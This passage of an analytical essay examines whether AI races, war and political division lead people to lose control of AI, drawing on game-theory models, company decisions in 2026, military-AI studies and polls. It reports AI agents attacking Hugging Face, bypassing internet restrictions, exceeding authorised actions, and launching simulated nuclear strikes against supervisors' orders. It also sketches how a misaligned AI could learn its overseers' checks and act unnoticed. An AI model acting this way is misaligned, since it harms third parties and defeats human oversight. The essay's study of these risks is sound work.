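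Both replies depend on AI giving a decisive advantage, so they don't apply to someone who wants a lead for ordinary commercial or military reasons. The claim about war also depends on states understanding the stakes. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over apparently harmless activity in a nuclear-armed country. They still think a state might risk war if it could see that its rival's AI was improving explosively.

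Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, focus on how racing reduces the time available for safety research. If racing doubles the pace of AI progress, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before a more dangerous one arrives. Advanced systems may be useful for safety research, but racing also shortens the time anyone has to use them for it.

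Much safety research also tests for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as the most capable system it has built is below the level it can handle. Tests can warn the developer that it is about to exceed that level. The warning is useful only if the developer can then stop, which is what a developer racing its competitors is least willing to do.

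Some dangers call for laws, public debate or agreements between governments, and better AI cannot speed these up much. Racing to develop AI leaves less time for them and encourages secrecy, so the public knows less about what it is debating.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a country could keep a large lead. A rival could train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, or steal the leader's finished model. People generally rate AI companies' computer security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means withstanding the best-funded state attackers. Catching up may also be cheaper than pushing ahead. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, one country might gain a large lead, but it would then be more likely to lose control of that AI.

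Racing can also increase enmity, which affects safety as much as the lead does in Armstrong and colleagues' formula. For example, a country with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 has a safety level of 0.5. If racing extends its lead to 0.3 but raises enmity to 1, its safety level falls to 0.3. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much hostility a race would add. Aschenbrenner's case holds only if racing increases the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity.

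The leader must also want to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to achieve "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

### Whether self-interest forces states to race

Even if a race is bad for everyone, states might be unable to avoid it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Supporters of racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct their view, think states are in a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman think they are in a trust dilemma. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one state, using each pair of authors'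 illustrative numbers.

| Whose view | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state needs very little trust in its rival to hold back. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. A state could therefore hold back even if it could see little of what its rival was doing.

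Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers, racing alone is no better for a state than mutual restraint, but racing is still better than being the only one to hold back. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. They warn against taking their exact numbers seriously, but the result follows from the order of the outcomes alone. Their case against racing depends on two further claims, that cooperation has benefits of its own and that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If cooperation raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state would hold back when it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. They take no stand on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

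Supporters and critics of racing disagree mainly about what a country would get if it raced alone and won. Supporters expect security and world leadership. Katzke and Futerman expect a serious risk of war or loss of control, and fear that the few people controlling the winning system could overthrow their own government. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

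Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which sensible leaders race despite the danger. American leaders are about to build superintelligence and believe there is a 10% chance that it will escape control and threaten human survival. If they hold back, they believe there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider just as bad. They go ahead because 10% is less than 20%. This illustrates premise 1, because a single decision-maker for both countries could avoid both risks by building nothing. Restraint would become rational if American leaders became confident that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%.

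### Whether the United States and China are racing

These arguments matter less if the two countries are not in a race, or not yet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that an actor races to AGI if the goal of getting there first primarily drives its decisions about advanced AI. By this definition, two countries can compete for chip sales, scientific prestige and better drones without racing to AGI.

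In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finds little evidence that China is racing to achieve superintelligence and lasting dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that he examined public statements, investment and the concentration of resources, and none supported the claim. He concludes that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat.

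American officials and executives have promoted the idea of an AI race with China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. OpenAI has argued that some regulations, such as those on copyright, would damage America's prospects against China. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said it was important to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying to past exaggerations of foreign threats by groups that had inside information and something to gain.

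The American government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting the chip-maker Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to do that if it thought its survival depended on beating China to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers released many leading models for anyone to download.

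This evidence is limited because it comes mostly from public sources, and a state with a secret programme would not announce it. Some of the evidence is also more than a year old, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. But the lack of public evidence means more here than it would for a small weapons project, because trying to build superintelligence with current methods would require data centres too large to hide.

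If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the United States and China can avoid a race, though American talk of one could still start it. Premise 1 could hold even without a race, because believing in one can weaken the limits on AI. If an American politician rejects a safety law for fear of China, American AI goes without that limit whether or not the fear is justified. American companies also compete with each other, and would do so even if China had no AI industry.

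### What AI companies did in 2026

Companies offer the most direct evidence on premise 1, because they set the limits on their own systems. If the premise is right, we would expect companies to be more careful when they are far ahead, and to say that they would slow down if their rivals did too. If a company put itself at a disadvantage by holding back while its rivals carried on, that would be evidence against the premise.

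Grey and Segerie report that no major AI company scored above a D for its preparations against existential risks in a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute. Competition may be one reason, but poor safety planning is not enough to confirm that competition weakens the limits placed on AI. Grey and Segerie list corporate indifference as a separate cause, and an indifferent monopoly could be just as unprepared.

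Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provided better evidence when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader's safety depends similarly on its lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic could defend the change by arguing that if the most careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead. But it would then be accepting premise 1, because the argument implies that competition stops a company from being as careful as it would like. The new policy does commit Anthropic to publishing risk reports and safety plans, so the company has not abandoned limits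 altogether.

The pauses in training and testing later that year are harder to reconcile with the idea that competition weakens the limits on AI. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

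OpenAI went further in September. An agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, Press Trust of India, 2026). *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

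These decisions show that companies in a race sometimes stop, which refutes a crude version of premise 1. OpenAI gave up a major release without waiting for its rivals to do the same. One explanation is that some safety is in a company's own interest. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and regulation. The racing model omits this motive because it assumes that safety is purely a disadvantage to a company until the final disaster.

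The same explanation shows why the pauses are only partly reassuring. OpenAI acted on faults that had already appeared. A misaligned system that behaved well until it was widely used would give no such warning, and a company would have no commercial reason to hold it back. Premise 1 also requires only that rivals are less careful than they would be if they cooperated, which is consistent with a few weeks of restraint. The incidents themselves could be evidence for the premise if OpenAI had contained its agents poorly to save time. News reports show that the containment failed, but not that competition was the reason.

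Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the clearest statement that companies would prefer to go slower together. Katzke and Futerman report that in 2024 he called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". But in September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. It made no such commitment on pace, as premise 1 would predict, because a company that slows down alone loses ground.

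Two of Dario Amodei's rivals publicly agreed with his suggestion to slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Their statements fit the premise, but they are weak evidence of what the companies would do, because agreeing in public is easy and the leading companies stand to gain from a slowdown that also holds back those behind them.

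Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, citing Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If each company can be relied on to stop when its own model is unsafe, coordination adds little and premise 1 is wrong, at least for companies. However, this requires every company to recognise the danger in time, and the unilateralist's curse applies to companies too. The American government wasn't pressing them to slow down either. In September President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

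## How war leads people to hand authority to AI

The risk of defeat gives a government at war a stronger reason than a company has to put AI into service early and to let it act without waiting for a person. A company that cuts its safety testing to beat a rival risks lawsuits and lost customers. The pressure on governments is the military half of premise 1.

Kempkey and colleagues explain how conflict could lead to loss of control of AI through haste, through giving AI more scope to act, or through hidden failures. They also raise objections to each pathway, some of them strong.

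### From conflict to loss of control

Kempkey and colleagues use "deployment" to mean building AI into systems that much else depends on, such as military command, logistics and intelligence. Suppose an army's AI system for planning supplies needs three more months of testing, but its soldiers are running out of ammunition now. If the army waits, it will lose lives and territory, and the enemy may be about to field a similar system. The army skips the tests and puts a system with undetected faults or hidden aims into service.

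This assumes that making AI safe takes time or reduces performance, and that leaders fear losing the war more than they fear a misaligned system. But alignment may turn out to take little time and barely affect performance. War may also make commanders more cautious, because a weapon that behaves unpredictably can lose a battle or bring down a government, and they may prefer a slower but more reliable system. That caution, like OpenAI's pauses in 2026, guards mainly against faults that show up in use. Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether conflict adds much to the haste that ordinary competition over AI would cause.

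A misaligned AI could most plausibly gain access and authority in a fragile state that has been at war for years. Officials have died, fled or joined the army, and the government uses AI for their work in intelligence, administration and planning. In that position, a misaligned system would learn, for example, who supervises it and what they check. If it could issue orders, it could act on its aims, and if nobody had to approve those orders, its behaviour could go unnoticed for a long time. This resembles the slow route to AI dominance that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that the state loses its officials to war instead of replacing them to save money.

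The effect depends on whether AI replaces officials or helps the ones who remain. A government that keeps people in charge of approving, auditing and overriding decisions could give AI a lot of work without giving up much control. AI might strengthen a weak state by keeping better records and reducing corruption, though Kempkey and colleagues consider this even more speculative.

Failures might be harder to detect and correct in wartime for two reasons. First, leaders who believe early use of AI will bring a decisive military advantage may commit to it in ways that are hard to undo. A fault may not appear for years, and once an army has reorganised its units around a system, removing it means reorganising again, perhaps mid-campaign. Second, wars bring together many AI systems from different makers, along with the people who use them. Two systems that each work as intended could still react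 to each other's precautions and set off an escalation that neither side wanted.

To stop a failure caused by an AI system, people would have to notice it, trace it to the system and then reach that system. A civil war could make each step impossible. Inspectors may be unable to enter the area. They may also be unable to tell whether sabotage, human error or a machine caused an explosion at an arms depot. If the cause is an AI system in a data centre on the front line, there may be no authority with both the legal right and the troops to shut it down.

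Kempkey and colleagues call this pathway the most speculative of the three. It relies on leaders believing in a decisive advantage, and many military systems may be too isolated to interact in dangerous ways. Satellite images and public online sources are also making war zones easier to observe. Intervening may therefore be a bigger problem than detecting what is happening, because a conflict splits control of territory even when outsiders can see it.

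Their fear of false precision is reasonable, because there is no record of wars in which people did or did not lose control of advanced AI. For their work on great-power war, they could draw on a study of 58 attempts by states to deter attacks on their allies, 41.4% of which failed, and on a database of 512 international crises since 1918. Without comparable data here, they judged whether each pathway was plausible, how severe its consequences would be, and whether smaller conflicts added to the danger from great-power war. Even the direction of some links is uncertain, since AI could either weaken or strengthen a government at war.

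The analysis leaves out war between great powers. The argument that war leads to hasty deployment would be stronger in that case, because the United States and China already have highly capable AI and it would not need to spread to smaller states and armed groups. But the argument that AI would replace officials would be weaker, because both countries have large bureaucracies and many trained people who could fill vacant posts.

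### When approval becomes a formality

Governments often respond to worries about military AI by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person approves each important action. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, said there is "always a human responsible for the use of force". But that person may not have had time to think about the decision.

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that this arrangement will break down in high-intensity war. Sensors and drones produce more choices, faster, and people cannot slow the enemy down while they think. If a system recommends a target every 20 seconds and an officer needs a minute to assess each one, then after an hour the officer has assessed 60 targets and 120 are waiting. Many of those recommendations are out of date because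 the targets have moved.

Hill and Gerras expect officers to cope in ways that keep their approval in place but remove the judgement behind it. An officer might bundle decisions together and approve fifty strikes as one plan, without knowing much about any of them. Another might accept whatever the machine recommends. A third might change the system's settings without permission, so that fewer decisions need a person at all. The essay's title comes from the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which Lucy has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that moves too fast. She hides the ones she misses in her hat and blouse, so her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to speed up. Similarly, officers who conceal that they cannot keep up may persuade their superiors that the system can go faster.

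The essay's real-world example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. An intelligence officer who used it said the targets never ended and another 36,000 were waiting. A second user described spending 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 36,000 targets in 200 hours, compared with 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

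On these accounts, the army delegated to Lavender the selection of targets and, in practice, most of the judgement about whether each selection was right. People still made the formal decision to approve a target, and neither officer suggested that Lavender could overrule someone who rejected one. People also decided to fight the war, build the system and rely on it, and they could have stopped using it. Lavender is therefore evidence that war can lead people to hand over judgement, but not that AI held power people could not take back.

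The Gaza case is also an imperfect test of Hill and Gerras's argument, which is mostly about enemies who force each other to decide at machine speed. Hamas had no comparable system that forced Israel to decide quickly. The Israeli army could have spent longer on each target if it had been willing to approve fewer of them, so its haste was due to its own goals as well as the machine's capabilities.

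Hill and Gerras think AI that kills without human approval is probably inevitable, though they don't welcome it, and they do not conclude that armies should slow down. They add that an AI system designed to weigh the risks to people might make more compassionate choices than an officer in a hurry. Their essay relies on reasoning and a few examples, not measurements, so it cannot show how often officers would defer to AI or how much time they would need to avoid doing so.

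Soldiers can also trust machines too little. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, writes in an essay for the Modern War Institute that people who distrust an automated system may not use it. He expects inexperienced leaders to defer to such systems more than veterans do, and says that people with enough expertise to check a system's output rarely work alongside it. If he is right, training could preserve some human judgement, at least where officers have time to use it.

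### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

The harm such deference could do depends partly on what the AI recommends. Several researchers have studied this by asking language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to play or advise national leaders.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a simulated world of eight invented nations. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled all eight. On each of 14 turns, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The three scenarios began with an invasion, a cyberattack and no conflict. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even in the peaceful scenario. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.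 Rivera and colleagues caution that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results. Much newer models have since replaced all five.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a later study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025 and saw some launch simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Better reasoning ability did not solve the problem. This behavior is closer to loss of control than recommending a strike, which still leaves the choice to a person.

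In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three models play opposing leaders of nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at once, announcing what they intended to do and then choosing an action, which could be different. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached or exceeded a given level of escalation, so a model that jumped straight to threatening a strategic attack (one on the enemy's homeland) also counts in the first column.

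| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how far GPT-5.2 chose to escalate. Payne's game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents and misunderstandings. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, although it had already chosen severe nuclear actions. Only Gemini chose to start an all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

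The game offered eight ways to back down, from a minor concession to surrender, and none of the models ever used one, even when losing. Nuclear threats also usually failed to calm the other side, which de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. When there was a deadline, it reached the nuclear level every time and won six out of eight games. A government that tested the model only without deadlines might have thought it harmless. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Twenty-one games are also too few to establish precise rates.

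The language a model reasons in can also affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single move in a game between a nuclear power and an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions never mentioned civilians or morality. In the scenario where the nuclear power was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to write out its reasoning in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked about a nuclear strike directly, so the launch rates are weak evidence of what the models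 would advise in a real crisis.

The largest of these experiments found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. In questions about a crisis or conflict, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. They chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers and, depending on the model, threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

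Part of the gap between these results and Payne's arises because his figures are for whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 28% of such games. Payne's figures of 64% to 86% are still far higher. Much of the remaining gap is probably because his models were trying to beat a rival that was also escalating, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single piece of advice with no opponent to defeat.

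Jensen and colleagues also put every question to each model five times. All five answers were the same for only 43% of the questions about escalation, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option only some of the time. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy between states. The study has no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice format leaves out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

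None of these experiments shows AI gaining power. The researchers gave each model the role of a leader or an adviser, and launching missiles did not increase a model's authority. A real AI adviser that kept recommending nuclear strikes could help cause a terrible war, but people would still have chosen to listen to it. Escalation matters indirectly, because a longer or more intense war would give people more reasons to delegate to AI.

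These results could lead governments to give AI either more authority or less. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games in Payne's tournament by escalating relentlessly, so a government that chose its AI by war-game results might choose an aggressive one. But there is also published evidence that these models are unpredictable. Their advice can change when an officer repeats a question or switches language, which is a good reason for governments, and for commanders who want predictable weapons, not to let AI make the decision.

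### Who decides on a nuclear launch

Governments have been most cautious about nuclear weapons, where the stakes are highest. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use them. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan; the exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Despite their rivalry, the United States and China publicly agreed on the principle in November 2024.

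The American armed forces do not seem in a hurry to automate nuclear operations. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say the Pentagon is focusing on using AI for planning, intelligence and office work. It has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran, while AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat". Some work continues, such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that nuclear weapons specialists asked why they needed to discuss AI when they had so many other problems.

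These facts count against a simple version of premise 1, in which rivalry makes states automate everything they can, but they are less reassuring about the decisions that come before a launch. A president might have a few minutes to decide whether to fire, with an AI system's warning that enemy missiles are about to launch as the reason to do so. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that American forces are moving toward this with "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict an enemy's nuclear launch and disable the weapons first. It cites government documents, contracts and statements by commanders. Its tone is openly alarmed, and evidence that the military is buying such tools does not show how far a president would trust them.

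Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon plan that would also bring AI closer to nuclear decisions. The plan would connect the Pentagon's command networks, including nuclear command and communications, and use AI to organise the information that reaches commanders. A promise that people will decide on launch would not stop the system from leaving information out of their briefing. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. These might include a minimum time for deciding, or a rule that an independent source must confirm any warning from AI.

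A government might also want to automate a nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if everyone expects the leader to hesitate at the last moment, but that hesitation no longer matters if a machine will carry out the threat. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter, to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses a survey experiment in the United Kingdom in which automated nuclear threats seemed more credible than threats that left the decision to people. Answers about an imaginary crisis are weak evidence of how governments would behave, but the experiment does identify a reason to give up human control on purpose. Here the commander values the machine because it is predictable, so a preference for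 predictable weapons does not always favour keeping people in charge.

Even a fully automatic launch system would not make AI the dominant party, because it would carry out a policy that people had chosen in advance. If it fired, it could kill hundreds of millions of people without putting any machine in charge of the survivors.

### The industry that AI depends on

War could also reduce AI's power. AI systems depend on chips and electricity, and they run mostly in large data centres that can't be moved. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and a war over the island could stop production almost at once. Replacement factories would take years to build and would need specialised machines and thousands of trained workers. Attacks on power stations would shut down even undamaged data centres.

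A war of this kind could make premise 1 true and premise 3 false. Armies might hand AI much of their authority in the first weeks, then lose the computers it ran on. The surviving AI systems would depend on human engineers and builders to repair power lines and make new chips. In Mohseni's model, this dependence would give people more leverage over AI, if enough skilled people survived and could work together.

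It is less clear how quickly AI would lose capability. Chips that survived the fighting could keep running existing models for years, even if too few remained to train new models. Governments would probably reserve the remaining chips for their armed forces. The total amount of AI would fall, but a larger share would do military work, where the pressure to delegate is greatest.

Most wars also do little damage to the AI industry. The fighting in Gaza and Ukraine has destroyed cities but has not damaged Taiwan's chip factories or America's data centres. A long stand-off between great powers could likewise push both sides to hand authority to AI without either attacking the other's computers. Fear of losing Taiwan also gives governments a reason to build chip factories elsewhere and to give data centres their own power supplies, which would make AI harder to destroy in a later war. The objection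 is therefore strong for a war between great powers that reaches Taiwan or their own territory, but weak for the smaller conflicts that Kempkey and colleagues study.

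## How political division and distrust prevent agreement on limits

Laws that bind every AI developer in a country would ease the competitive pressure on companies. According to premise 2, politically divided societies fail to set or keep such limits.

### A model of a divided movement

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, start from a disagreement among critics of AI. Some worry most about present harms, such as illustrators losing income to image generators, and others about future dangers. To work out the harm such a split does, they imagine two opposing movements. One wants to restrict AI to uses that help people in their work instead of replacing them, and the other wants to stop any such restrictions.

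The movement for restrictions has m parts and its opponent has n. The opponent's total strength is s times the movement's, where strength includes money, staff, public support and morale. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, which then fight a series of battles, one part against one part. A battle might be a lawsuit or a strike. The chance of winning it is proportional to the strength of the part that fights it, so the movement wins each battle with probability

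p = 1 / (1 + sm/n)

The movement wins the whole conflict if it gets n battles ahead before it falls m battles behind. Mathematicians know this as the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet one coin at a time until one of them has none left. The movement's chance of winning is

q = [1 − (sm/n)^m] / [1 − (sm/n)^(m+n)]

or m/(m + n) if sm = n. The table shows the results against an opponent with two parts.

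| Parts in the movement | Opponent twice as strong (s = 2) | Opponent half as strong (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 76% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 6% | 67% |

Splitting up against a stronger opponent is disastrous. A united movement wins half its battles, while a movement in four parts wins only a fifth, and being able to survive more defeats does not make up for that. Against a weaker opponent, full unity is not always best. A united movement wins 80% of its battles but is finished if it loses the first one, while a movement split in two wins only 67% but can recover from an early defeat.

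Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is the best choice against any sufficiently strong opponent. Against an opponent with two parts, for example, a united movement does better than one split in two whenever the opponent has more than two-thirds of the movement's strength. The movement also gains when its opponent divides. If an opponent twice as strong splits from two parts into four, a united movement's chance of winning rises from 33% to 52%.

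### Why people refuse to unite

Unity has a price. A lawyer whose own job seems safe might have to help pay for the illustrators' lawsuit. Let c be what a member pays for unity, b the benefit that victory would bring that member each year, and r the rate at which the member discounts the future. Moving from m₀ parts to a smaller number, m₁, is worthwhile for the member if

[q(m₁) − q(m₀)] × b / (e^r − 1) > c

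The first term is the improvement in the chance of winning, and the second is the present value of all future benefits. Suppose the opponent is twice as strong, and uniting a movement split in two would raise its chance of winning by 13 percentage points but require members to give up the equivalent of one year's benefit. For a member who discounts the future at 5% a year, the improvement is worth about 2.6 times the loss, so the member agrees. At 20% a year, it is worth only 0.6 times the loss, so the member refuses. Any member can veto unity in this model, so a single short-sighted member can keep the movement divided.

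Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect. Some members may underestimate what they stand to lose, or expect to gain from the other side's victory. A member who thinks the opponent is ten times as strong will see little point in uniting, because it would raise the chance of winning only from 1% to 3%. A member who wrongly thinks the opponent is half as strong will believe that uniting would lower the chance of winning from 80% to 76%.

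Park and Tegmark offer real cases as preliminary support. In 2022 many digital artists decided image generators were overhyped and waited to see what happened. A year later the generators had improved enough to take work from them. In an older example, packaging companies and their associates, including Coca-Cola, created the anti-litter charity Keep America Beautiful. Its advertisements told people to stop littering, which split environmentalists who wanted to clean up immediately from those who wanted less packaging.

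Their evidence about the AI industry is weaker. They collect remarks by its leaders that could discourage opponents from uniting, and accept that such remarks don't prove an intent to divide. But their categories are so broad that almost any remark would fit. For example, they list a remark that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars as a cause of complacency, and Sam Altman's quip that AI will probably end the world as a cause of defeatism.

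The opponent in this model is a human movement of companies and their supporters. If it wins, AI spreads without restrictions, and the model does not cover what happens next. No AI system in the model has aims or gains power, so the model supports premise 2 but has no bearing on premise 3. The model also assumes that a movement's total strength stays the same when it unites. A trade union and a free-market think tank might both fear superintelligence, but each could lose supporters by campaigning with the other.

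### Trusting machines more than people

Even people who see the danger may not trust each other enough to act on it. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a March 2025 talk in Beijing, Harari says he asks the people leading AI development why they move so fast despite the risks. Almost all of them say they would like to be more careful but can't trust their competitors to slow down too. He then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they are building, and the same people say yes.

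Harari thinks they have this backwards. People have thousands of years of experience with one another, understand the human craving for power, and have found ways to keep it in check, but they have almost no experience with AI. He also thinks careful design cannot settle the matter, because a system that learns can change in ways its designers did not expect.

A developer could answer that there is no paradox. If a rival is going to build superintelligence anyway, the choice is between two AI systems, and a developer can prefer its own without trusting it much. The American leaders in Katzke and Futerman's example reason this way. But this answer assumes that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, which is likely partly because each developer expects the others to build it. Harari's evidence is also anecdotal, since he doesn't name the people he asked or say how many there were.

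He concludes that humans can control AI together, but "if we fight one another, AI will control us". The paradox helps explain why developers will not slow down, but it does not explain how AI would gain control.

Distrust of government can also stand in the way of limits. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that a state in control of AI might use it against disobedient citizens. The article considers AI much less risky if individuals, companies and decentralised governments can share it. A dictatorship equipped with AI is a real danger, and a person who fears the state more than AI has a reason to oppose almost any law strong enough to limit AI, even if they distrust AI too.

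### What American voters want

Democrats and Republicans in the United States mostly agree on limiting AI, though Democrats are somewhat more supportive. This suggests that party division is not the main obstacle to limits. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a national survey in which majorities of both parties wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. Party made no significant difference once race, education, age, ideology and similar characteristics were taken into account.

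Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports how many people think the government has done too little to regulate AI, a question the centre repeated that summer. YouGov (2026) asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a similar question from the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. A survey for Politico, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), covered pausing AI development and grouped respondents by their 2024 presidential vote.

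| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Government should regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% |
| Politico, in The Blaze, September 2026 | Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 58% | 44% |
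| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

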